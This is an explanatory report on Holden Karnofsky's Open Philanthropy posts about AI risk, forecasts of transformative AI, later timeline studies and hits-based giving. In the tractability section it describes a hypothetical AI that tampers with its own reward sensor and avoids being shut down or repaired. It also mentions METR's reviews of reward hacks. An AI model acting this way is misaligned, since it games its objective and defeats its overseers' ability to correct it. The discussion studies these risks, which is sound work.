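# Holden Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy Blog Writing, 2014 to 2021

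## Karnofsky's early doubts about AI risk and his change of mind

Holden Karnofsky is an American nonprofit executive who has spent most of his career trying to work out where donated money does the most good. In 2007 he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, which recommends charities with strong evidence behind them, mostly ones that serve very poor people. He went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, and explained its choices in many blog posts between 2014 and 2021. He left in April 2024 and has since joined Anthropic, a leading AI company, which gives him a stake in the questions he wrote about.

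Both organizations have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with given resources. In *Transcript Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, Klein presented Karnofsky as the person who best represents two impulses in the movement that sometimes conflict: measuring what charities achieve, and taking speculative threats such as AI seriously because so many future lives may depend on them. Karnofsky was publicly skeptical of the speculative side in 2012, but by 2016 he was funding it.

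The project behind that funding began as GiveWell Labs, which GiveWell announced in September 2011 to look at giving that could not meet its usual standard of proof. Its partner was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and the main source of the money. Karnofsky (2014) announced a new name on August 20, 2014, in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*. "Open" referred both to the range of causes under consideration and to the practice of publishing the reasoning. The project was still only a brand, and its staff formally belonged to GiveWell or Good Ventures. According to InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks political funders, it became an independent organization in 2017 and took its current name, Coefficient Giving, in 2025.

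Much of the reasoning in the posts uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A grant with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives, and no effect otherwise, has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 lives, which beats a grant that is certain to save 50. The method causes problems when the stakes are astronomical and the probability is a guess, because a big enough payoff can make a one-in-a-billion chance look like the best grant. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's Mugging, and Karnofsky returned to it in 2016.

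Open Philanthropy applied three tests when choosing a cause, as opposed to a single grant. Importance is how many people a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little others do about it (in 2014 the staff still used the opposite term, "crowdedness"). Tractability is how much money can help.

### The 2012 critique

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, from people who later became part of the effective altruism community. They told him about the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was concerned about the value alignment problem, which is that a very powerful AI system might have goals that don't fit human values, and that this could lead to catastrophe.

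In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, written in 2016, Karnofsky recalled thinking that such systems were possible in principle, that they could transform society, and that nothing guaranteed they would be friendly. But he felt unqualified to judge the argument, so he looked at who endorsed it. Hardly anyone with relevant-seeming expertise did, and he concluded that the experts probably had strong counterarguments, even though he did not know what they were.

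In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the organization. As he reconstructed SI's argument, someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer far more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, within 20 to 100 years. The AGI would try to maximize a utility function, which is a numerical score for states of the world, and humans would be unable to stop it. Nearly any function chosen without great care would lead to ruin, because the things humans value are a tiny part of what is possible. Someone must therefore work out a theory of "Friendly" utility functions before an AGI is built.

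His best-known objection challenged the assumption that an AGI would act to maximize a score. Google Maps plans routes far better than a person can. It scores many possible routes for distance and traffic, then displays the best one, which the user is free to ignore. Nothing in this design creates an incentive to deceive anyone. Karnofsky called software of this kind a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both start by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a set of data. An agent then executes A, while a tool shows A to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. He argued that in almost all existing software the calculation is a separate step, so programmers can leave out the execution. He thought a tool-AGI would be extraordinarily useful and much safer, and that it could later help people design a safe agent, which would make the institute's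 theory obsolete.

Some supporters of the institute had told Karnofsky that an AI rewriting its own code would inevitably become an agent. He answered that one could stop the process after a set number of rounds and be left with a better tool. Others said people would build agents deliberately, to outrace their rivals. He thought a programmer that reckless would ignore safety theory too, so the remedy was security. Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier essay that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, an argument Karnofsky found vague. Yudkowsky returned to the subject in June 2012 with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*.

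The argument assumes that engineers can separate the scoring from the acting and that people can follow the scoring. Both assumptions hold for Google Maps, but they may not hold for a system that learns its behavior by trial and error. For that reason, and because AI companies now routinely sell agents, Karnofsky's view of tools as the default now looks mistaken.

Another of his objections was that switching on an AGI would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if a hundred of the world's most capable people had checked a proof that it was Friendly. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant. Both figures were intuitions, and he admitted that he had no tight argument for the first.

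The rest of the critique concerned the organization. It had few impressive endorsements, it avoided tests of its own ability, and in 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, when its budget for the year was $541,080. Luke Muehlhauser, its director, read a draft and replied that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky still called reducing global catastrophic risks, those that could set back or end civilization worldwide, a relatively high-potential cause.

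### From the 2014 posts to a first grant

In 2014 the staff wanted to commit to causes within two fields, U.S. policy and global catastrophic risks. A commitment meant having at least one person work on the cause for several years and being ready to spend $5–30 million a year. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger (2014) rated catastrophic risks as a class high on importance and neglectedness but low on tractability, because humanity has little experience dealing with them and a funder would struggle to know whether its money had helped.

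Berger then argued that man-made risks deserve more worry than natural ones. Suppose nature gave humanity a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years. The chance of surviving 300,000 years, roughly the age of the species, would be about 4% (0.9^30). Since humans are still here, the natural risk is probably lower than that, though Berger noted that this inference is a little suspect because only survivors can make it. New technologies have no such track record. He ranked biosecurity first, then geoengineering research, then AI, on which he was inclined to defer to the experts, most of whom seemed unworried.

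Karnofsky added a note to the post saying that he found AI considerably more promising. He thought the stakes justified work even if success was relatively unlikely. He wanted to know whether experts were inactive because they had good grounds for confidence or because nobody had looked, and he guessed the latter.

Karnofsky had not come to believe that the far future outweighs everything else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *Astronomical Waste* that reducing existential risk should come before all other goals because the number of possible future lives is so large. In *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, Karnofsky (2014) agreed that most of a donor's impact may fall on future generations. He saw no obvious flaw in Bostrom's logic, but gave it only limited weight because it relied on specific, largely speculative predictions about the distant future. He added that people who did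 tangible good in their own time had a far better record of improving the future than people who acted on theories about it. As late as October, *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* (Karnofsky, 2014) listed AI only as a potential contender, behind biosecurity and geoengineering.

Two events then led Open Philanthropy to take AI risk more seriously. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that an AI much more capable than humans could escape their control. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Many AI researchers signed the open letter that followed, which called for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and Elon Musk pledged $10 million for this research. Open Philanthropy (2015) described the conference as "a major update" in its March review of catastrophic risks. It still ranked biosecurity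 first, partly because Musk's funding made it unclear whether AI safety was still neglected.

In August 2015 Open Philanthropy's staff published *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the results of a shallow investigation, their term for a brief look that helps decide what to study further. It covered both loss of control over AI agents and the use of AI as a weapon or for social control. The standard illustration of lost control is Bostrom's factory AI, which has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible and converts the Earth into paperclips. The harm comes from its pursuit of a badly specified goal, even though it understands its makers. The staff had searched for sophisticated arguments against preparing for such risks and found them largely unconvincing. They still listed Karnofsky's old idea, that tools might arrive before agents and change the situation,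 among the open uncertainties.

Open Philanthropy's first sizable contribution to AI safety went to the research competition that Musk's gift had made possible. About 300 applicants requested nearly $100 million in total, and the gift provided $6 million for the round. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the staff added $1,186,000 so that the review panel could fund every proposal it ranked among the strongest. The aim was to build a field as much as to fund research, since good academics who were rejected might not come back.

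Two years later, Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) gave a mixed assessment of the grant. About eight of the 37 funded projects had been below the funding cutoff before the extra money was added, and six of those had gone fairly well. Howie Lempel, who had handled the grant, thought it was worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time. Staff had also become more worried that some researchers would relabel work they already planned to do.

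### What changed his mind

Karnofsky (2016) described the shift in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published on September 6 of that year with the longer first-person document attached. He had changed his views on AI risk, on the effective altruism community, and on how much a good idea needs "feedback loops", in which people try something, see how it goes, adjust and try again.

Karnofsky had approached AI risk with the theory that the more important a topic is, the more likely it is that some community of qualified people has mastered it. He gave up this theory in stages. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met people in machine learning who told him that their colleagues had no concrete reasons to dismiss the subject, but had little interest in it or feared looking unserious. He had skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before publication, found its message very similar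 to what MIRI had been arguing for years, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it won wide attention, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that the alignment problem was real. No AI researcher he read used anything like the tool-agent distinction to answer Bostrom. The reports from Puerto Rico finally convinced him that no academic field could be considered the home of expertise on AI risk.

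Nearly all of this is evidence about what other people thought. Karnofsky said the book offered him little that was new except clarity. The one new technical argument on his list came from reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding it for good results. Reinforcement learning seemed to make an agent easier to build than a tool, and together with deep learning it made a system's internal reasoning very hard to read. This undercut both conditions his 2012 objection depended on. But he gave the argument as a secondary factor, in the longer document, and put the reactions of experts first.

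Karnofsky's doubt had rested on the silence of experts, so finding out why they were silent was the right way to test it. Learning that they had not thought about the question removed a reason to doubt the risk, but it was not evidence that the risk was real. The argument for that was still the one Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been making since before 2012.

The staff's use of the Puerto Rico letter has a related weakness. If the signatories meant to support research on loss of control, Open Philanthropy counted that as a reason to take the risk seriously. If they signed without meaning to support such research, the staff took this as a lack of engagement with the risk, and counted that as a reason for concern too. Both readings are evidence against the signatories having a strong rebuttal ready, but we can learn little from either about how likely the catastrophe is.

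His opinion of effective altruists changed over the same period. He had liked their style from the start but suspected that this was a weakness in himself, because they drew startling conclusions from short, abstract arguments and had few accomplishments. By 2016 he credited them with spotting AI risk early. He had also found that other causes they favored, such as farm animal welfare and biosecurity, did well on Open Philanthropy's three tests. When he talked with them in person, they usually claimed probabilities of at least 1% or 10% for the scenarios that worried them, rather than relying on infinitesimal chances. He now regarded the community as the closest thing his organization had to a peer group, and Open Philanthropy began making grants to help it grow.

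Karnofsky's evidence was partly circular, because he trusted effective altruists more for having been right about AI and took the AI argument more seriously because he trusted them. He acknowledged that each change had driven the other, but did not say how much of either would remain without the other. The social group involved was also small. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who led the grants to the effective altruism community, though he judged his social life a relatively minor influence. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, commented on a draft of the 2012 critique, advised on the 2015 investigation and sat on the Future of Life Institute's review panel.

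His change of mind about feedback loops was the most general, and he found it the hardest to trace. In 2007 he had believed that a person's unaided reasoning is extremely unreliable and that good ideas come from repeated trial or from competition. He was later surprised by how many of the 100 claimed successes in a study of the history of philanthropy looked real and close to the donor's original plan. Bell Labs and the U.S. defense research agency DARPA had produced great value under little competition. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham had reasoned from simple premises that slavery should be abolished and women should have equal rights, conclusions many people of his day found repugnant.

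This evidence was new to him and had nothing to do with anyone's opinion of AI. It is also the weakest of the three kinds, because people remember the reasoners who turned out to be right. Karnofsky saw this problem and thought the successes were too frequent to be luck, but he had kept no good records of his reading. Only two years earlier, in the post on the far future, he had written that he knew of few cases where acting on speculative arguments had worked out well. His revised position was moderate. He still thought that feedback loops were very powerful and that most effective altruists gave them too little weight.

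Karnofsky did not think he had been foolish to reject the arguments. He wrote that he had understood them and had changed his mind because of new observations, not because someone had pointed out a fallacy in his reasoning. He planned to be slower to treat a lack of expert endorsement as proof that an argument fails. He also planned to spend more time on strange ideas that might be very important, but he still would not bet on one before investigating it thoroughly.

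## Judging whether AI risk deserved priority

Karnofsky made the case for prioritizing AI risk in two posts in May 2016, four months before he explained how his views had changed. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) described the kind of AI that concerned him and estimated how soon it might arrive. In the companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, he applied the three tests of a cause. He planned to devote more senior staff time to AI that year than to any other cause, and to review the decision after about a year.

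### What counts as transformative AI

Karnofsky started by asking which events had changed human life the most, and chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He then asked whether anything a funder might work on could compare. He thought most causes could not, but that AI might bring about a change of that size. He therefore roughly defined transformative AI as AI that leads to a transition at least as significant as one of those revolutions.

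This leaves a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition. An AI development qualifies if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- AI systems can do everything human scientists do, without human help, to develop a technology that people come to see as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of world wages, without human help and for about what it would cost to employ people.
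- A technology that itself consists of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a transition.

Neither definition strictly implies the other, but he thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. He used the detailed definition for his forecast, partly because it helps people judge later whether it has been met.

Karnofsky preferred the term "transformative AI" to alternatives because their definitions are stricter. Bostrom's "superintelligence" greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, and AGI can perform any intellectual task that a human can. Transformative AI might do neither. For example, a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments could speed up science enormously and still lack many human abilities. Karnofsky wanted to include such cases because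 their risks might differ from those of a superintelligence. They also affected his estimate of when transformative AI might arrive, since AI could become transformative by many routes, most of which don't require engineers to copy the whole human mind.

### The forecast

Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He called this view moderately robust, meaning he was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that the estimate would be at least 1%. If he had not held this view, he would probably still have funded work on AI risk, but he would not have ranked it so high.

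Karnofsky looked at expert opinion first. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Karnofsky thought Ng might be right about some forms of AI but could find no systematic argument for the view, so he turned to surveys. In the most useful one, published in 2014, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked researchers by what year there would be a 10% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034.

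Both dates fell within his 20 years, but he gave them little weight because he believed the researchers had answered without much thought. Their dates might be too early if those who agreed to answer were enthusiasts, or too late if they had projected past progress forward without allowing for how quickly money and people were then entering the field.

Trends in computing helped even less, because processing power is only loosely connected to what software can do with it. Luke Muehlhauser, by then on Open Philanthropy's staff, had reviewed estimates of when an affordable computer would match the processing power of a human brain. Karnofsky concluded that this might already have happened and had a reasonable chance of happening within 20 years.

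He put more weight on the record of deep learning, a general method of fitting very complex models to data. In a standard image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. Speech recognition error rates on one set of recorded telephone calls fell from about 24% in 2011 to about 8% in 2015. A single system learned to play many Atari games at a human level without adjustment for each game. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four of five games.

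Karnofsky gave more weight to the breadth of these results than to any one of them. Many people he spoke to assumed that each human activity, such as reading papers or designing an experiment, would need its own algorithm, so AI would advance one specialty at a time. Others suspected that the brain reuses a small set of algorithms, in which case one breakthrough could bring progress in almost every area. He thought neither neuroscience nor AI research had settled the question, but he took deep learning as some evidence for the second view. He saw a real possibility that one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope would be enough for transformative AI.

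Karnofsky's most important evidence was a document he could not publish. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt were early-career researchers and close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. Amodei and Olah later helped found Anthropic. The three spent several months listing the "core open problems" in AI, the kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not yet reproduced. After a meeting at Open Philanthropy's offices, three more early-career researchers joined them.

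The list of problems was not clearly long. Many might have overlapping solutions, and some might be solved by further improvements in deep learning. None seemed certain to need decades of trial and error, although a few, such as unsupervised learning (learning from unlabeled data), could prove very hard and slow everything down. Karnofsky contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where he could name several difficult steps, some of which would clearly take a long time. Together, the group's personal estimates suggested at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

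Karnofsky's forecast was thus almost the same as his advisors'. The surveys and computing trends were consistent with it, but he admitted that they could not support it alone. The remaining support was the judgment of six people about the limits of their own field. A list of known problems is a poor guide to how many are unknown, and Karnofsky thought it highly possible that the group had missed many. He had discussed the conclusions with a good number of other AI researchers and saw few signs that they found the conclusions unreasonable, but those conversations were confidential and often short.

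The advisors' optimism has held up well on one point. Karnofsky singled out the difficulty of learning from unlabeled data as a possible cause of a slowdown, but such learning became a main source of progress. Today's language models learn mainly by predicting unlabeled text.

He also considered two general reasons for doubt. The first was that AI researchers had raised false hopes before, and he thought Open Philanthropy might well have believed them at the time. But Muehlhauser's history of AI forecasts showed only one clear period of excessive optimism, which ended by the mid-1970s. The second was that such an extreme claim needs unusually strong evidence. Karnofsky partly agreed, but noted that humanity had gone through two such transitions in the last 10,000 years, one within the last 300.

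### Pascal's Mugging and the limits of openness

Karnofsky had earlier accused AI safety advocates of something like Pascal's Mugging, and he still rejected the argument that a probability must be fairly high because nobody can prove it is low. He gave several reasons why his own probability estimate was different.

Karnofsky argued that his investigation could have led him to a lower estimate, and would have if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied or if the advisors had given lower estimates. He also argued that 10% is large enough for a person to compare with other probabilities. He put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at no more than 5%, and gave the same figure for a highly effective drug against a broad range of cancers. He thought that pushing his estimate below 10% would take at least 6 to 12 months of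 further work.

This is a good defense of the forecast, but a funder also needs to estimate the chance that transformative AI leads to catastrophe and the share of that danger that a grant removes. Karnofsky published no figures for these, but suppose they are 5% and one in a thousand. With the forecast at 10%, the chance that the grant prevents a catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.001, or five in a million. A chance that small is not a reason to refuse the grant, since a single vote in a national election is even less likely to decide the result. But it is far below the 5% and 10% that he said he could tell apart, so the old objection still applies to the rest of the calculation.

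Karnofsky acknowledged that outsiders could check only some of this. Anyone could repeat his search for surveys and trends, and a reader with some technical help could assess the progress in deep learning. But assessing the open problems required either becoming an expert or building the kind of trust he had with his advisors. He wrote that it was not realistic to aim to be highly convincing. This was a big exception to the openness that Open Philanthropy was named for, and it applied to the most important input.

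### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

In the companion post, Karnofsky wrote that he expected AI to do far more good than harm. He argued that its risks were important because it could contribute to two kinds of catastrophe, misuse and accidents. A dictator or terrorist group might misuse very powerful technologies that AI had helped develop faster. AI systems might also cause accidents by pursuing goals their makers did not intend, as in Bostrom's paperclip example, or by failing to notice a change in their circumstances. Such failures might appear only in complicated real situations, so a system could pass its tests and still be dangerous, especially if companies were racing to release it.

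Karnofsky's impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, since people would take precautions. He found that opinions on the size of the risk varied widely. He gave less attention to job losses, which he expected to happen gradually and to attract more help from others.

He then compared AI with Open Philanthropy's other options. A successful campaign on U.S. policy might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought the stakes of transformative AI were so much higher that they more than made up for there being only a 10% chance that it would matter within 20 years. He also considered cheap clean energy, radically better manufacturing and major advances in biology. He thought such changes were not much more likely than transformative AI, though he named a pandemic as the one major exception. He also thought AI could bring nearly all of these changes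 forward.

On neglectedness, Karnofsky found that AI research was a large and well-funded field, but very few people worked on the risks. The organizations working on those risks were mostly part of effective altruism and had little contact with mainstream researchers, who had little career incentive to take an interest. Elon Musk had shifted his attention to OpenAI, then a new nonprofit laboratory, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

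Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest reservation, because he had thought transformative AI would look so different from current systems that early safety research would be useless. That argument is weaker if the technology might arrive within 20 years, and his conversations had also persuaded him that researchers could already work on well-defined problems.

His example was a system that tampers with its own reward. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had built a program that learned to play Atari games by maximizing its score. Inside a game, it could do this only by playing well. A more capable system with access to the real world might instead alter the sensor that reports its reward, fix the reading at its maximum, and then avoid being shut down or repaired for as long as possible. This would be a mathematically correct solution to the problem its designers set. The research task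 is to design a system that pursues the goal itself instead of the signal that represents it.

A milder form of the problem is now routine. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, searches its results for "reward hacks", which earn a model credit it does not deserve. Several people then review the suspicious cases. This supports Karnofsky's claim that the problem was worth studying early, though it doesn't show that grants made in 2016 led to progress on it.

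He was less sure what to do about misuse. He wanted more institutions to plan for different scenarios, but worried that people paid to discuss the danger would exaggerate it to get attention. That could lead to bad press and then to premature regulation, which he thought would slow useful systems or drive research underground or abroad. It could also turn AI researchers against the subject. Since the topic was already getting a lot of attention, he thought careful analysis would help, even if its conclusion was that governments should wait.

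Open Philanthropy had also looked for critics. Its staff asked to talk with 35 AI researchers they did not know well, and 25 agreed. About three-quarters of the 25 were senior researchers or tenure-track academics. The staff met fewer strong skeptics than they had expected, and most people seemed broadly supportive, which made the staff slightly more confident. This evidence was limited, because most of the people they spoke to had spent little time on the question, and a few well-known researchers they suspected were skeptical had declined to talk.

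Karnofsky considered prioritizing AI risk a bet worth making despite his reservations. One of his reservations was that his closest advisors and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing one another's views. He also thought AI companies might do all the useful safety work themselves, or that preventing catastrophic accidents might turn out to be easy.

A year later his colleague Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI program, reported in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017) that the cause was still highly neglected and looked somewhat more tractable, because finding common ground with AI researchers had been easier than expected. He also restated the forecast as a more than 10% chance by 2036, so that the deadline would not move back each year.

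### How later studies revised the forecast

Open Philanthropy then tried to replace private conversations with models that anyone could inspect. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors. Part 1* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on the staff, estimated when someone could afford the computation needed to train a transformative model. She based her guesses about the amount of computation on biology. One was the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and a much larger one was the computation involved in all of evolution. She then projected hardware prices, improvements in algorithms and how much companies would be willing to spend. According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, she divided 90% of her probability among these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Her median date was 2052. When she shared the draft, she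 warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, her colleague Tom Davidson (2021) deliberately ignored how AI works and treated the history of the field as a series of failed attempts to build AGI. If the chance of success on the first attempt is 1/N, then by a standard rule the chance on the next attempt after n failures is 1/(N + n). Counting each year since the field began in 1956 as an attempt gives 64 failures by the end of 2020. With N = 300, the chance for 2021 was therefore 1/364, and the chance of at least one success by 2036 was 1 − 363/379, or about 4%.

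Davidson also tried counting attempts by the amount of research done or computation used. Both have grown quickly, so this method counts many more attempts in the years to 2036 and gives a higher probability. He chose 2036 to allow comparison with Karnofsky's forecast. His central estimate for that year was 8%, and other plausible assumptions gave 1% to 18%. For 2100, he put the probability at 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%.

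Davidson's 8% was slightly lower than Karnofsky's 10%, but Davidson was forecasting something harder to achieve. Open Philanthropy's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* defines AGI as software that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, whereas transformative AI might do much less. Davidson's method also leaves out everything that had impressed Karnofsky about deep learning. If a forecaster who knows nothing about the technology should already start near 8%, then 10% was not an extraordinary claim. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI to 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, partly because AI had progressed surprisingly fast.

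### The forecast at the halfway point

AI has not yet met either of Karnofsky's definitions, but ten years into the window, the chance that it will by 2036 looks much higher than 10%. There has been a great deal of news in those ten years, and most of it points to earlier dates. Without that news, a 10% chance spread evenly over the 20 years would have fallen to about 5% for the remaining ten.

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was around an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed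 METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Even close observers have struggled to predict AI progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, Cotra (2026) concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. The November figure is closer to her first guess, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

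Doing long software tasks is still far from doing the work that earns half of the world's wages. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, which involve other people and have no automatic score, and that its human times reflect newcomers, who take longer than experienced employees. Tests on actual work show the difference. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results as they would judge a colleague's. The best models scored 65% in October. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested newer models in November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82%, but none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task.

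Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the popular forecasts have ignored this gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, projections based on METR's chart gave horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust claims that AI is about to take over most jobs. It is a weaker objection to Karnofsky's forecast, which allows another ten years. A factor of 41 is a little over five doublings, which would take about 19 months at METR's current pace, though Naam argues that horizons on real work are growing more slowly.

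AI may pass Karnofsky's test about scientists before the one about wages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up work at Karnofsky's current employer. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its predictions within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without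 AI. Such a system would nearly pass the test about scientists, which also requires the AI to be able to develop a world-changing technology.

The models still lack judgment about which research is worth doing. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Karnofsky's advisors had anticipated something like this in 2016, when they told him that creativity would not be a major obstacle once a system understood a problem well and knew how to evaluate possible solutions. Models are now strongest where a computer can check the answer, and it is unclear how quickly they will improve on other tasks.

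Outsiders still can't examine some of the most important evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR's staff were quite unsure how to interpret what they saw. Unlike Karnofsky's readers, today's readers can see a list of what is missing, but they again have to trust a few people with private access on the speed of AI research.

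## Choosing grants under hits-based giving

"Hits-based Giving," published in April 2016, a month before Karnofsky's posts on AI, explains how he planned to choose grants within a cause. He expected most of the grants to fail. But he suspected that much of the good philanthropy does comes from a few hits, meaning successes large enough to make up for many failures, and he was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

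### Why accept so much failure

Karnofsky's example compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. The expected value of the risky grant is (0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 5,000) = 500 deaths prevented, so he considered the two equally promising. The risky grant would be better at an 11% chance of success and worse at 9%.

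A funder who follows this rule must accept long runs of failure. If it makes ten grants like the risky one, and their results don't depend on each other, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The funder also has to know the odds, because if the true chance of success is 5% rather than 10%, the risky grant prevents only 250 deaths on average, half as many as the safe one.

Karnofsky had three reasons to think that expected value would often favor risky grants. One was the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on crops for poor countries, which many people believe started the Green Revolution and saved over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a feminist philanthropist, was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, according to Jonathan Eig, who wrote about her. Conservative donors spent heavily on a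 long-term effort to change the American legal profession, with no way of predicting whether it would work. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good.

Examples like these are open to survivorship bias, because people remember the successes and forget the failures. Karnofsky conceded in a footnote that he did not know how many failed projects there had been for each success. He argued that he had not searched through a huge number of donors, since each donor in his examples would probably have been on a short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issue. This only partly answers the objection, because it limits the number of donors but not the number of grants each of them made, and his argument depends on the total cost of the failures.

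He also argued that philanthropists are better suited to risky projects than other institutions are. Governments and investors have more money, but philanthropists face much less pressure to earn a return or win over the public, so they can back ideas that will take decades to produce results or that only a specialist would recognize as important.

His last argument compared hits-based giving to venture capital, where investors expect a few very successful companies to make up for many failures. He thought the approach might suit philanthropy even better, because a donor doesn't need a financial return. But two differences matter a great deal for AI. A grant can do harm, whereas investors can usually lose no more than they put in. A donor may also never learn what a grant achieved, whereas investors eventually find out what each company was worth.

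### The rules he rejected

Karnofsky judged the usual rules of careful giving by whether they were compatible with the best grants imaginable. He thought a hits-based funder should drop any rule that would have discouraged something like the Green Revolution, even if the rule was sensible elsewhere. This meant dropping much of what GiveWell's readers expected from him.

Karnofsky would not require strong evidence for a grant, because such evidence takes time and money to gather and so usually exists only for ideas that others have already explored and funded. He would not defer to experts either, partly because changing expert opinion on an important subject could itself be a hit. He still thought it would be a bad sign if nobody with long experience of an issue agreed with him. When experts disagreed, he was prepared to take a side.

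Karnofsky also gave up on justifying every grant convincingly in writing. He feared that staff would avoid a good grant because the case for it was too complicated to explain. He therefore separated the decision from the public explanation. Staff recommended grants in internal documents, and other staff rewrote these for the public after the main idea was approved. Readers should be able to see the main pros and cons, the key premises and the process, but might still not know whether the decision was right.

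Most controversially, Karnofsky chose not to put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. He lived with friends from the effective altruism community, and some of the people whose advice he valued most might also ask for money. He reasoned that if a few grants do most of the good, a rule excluding friends' ideas could exclude the best grant. He acknowledged a "greatly elevated risk" that such ties would distort his judgment. As safeguards, staff would disclose their connections to the people making the decision, look for the best counterarguments, and consult colleagues without such ties.

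But friendship can also make a bad project look like a hit. A funder that picks the grants with the highest apparent upside will tend to pick the ones it has overestimated most. Strong evidence, expert agreement and a convincing public explanation would help catch the mistake, but Karnofsky had already decided not to insist on them.

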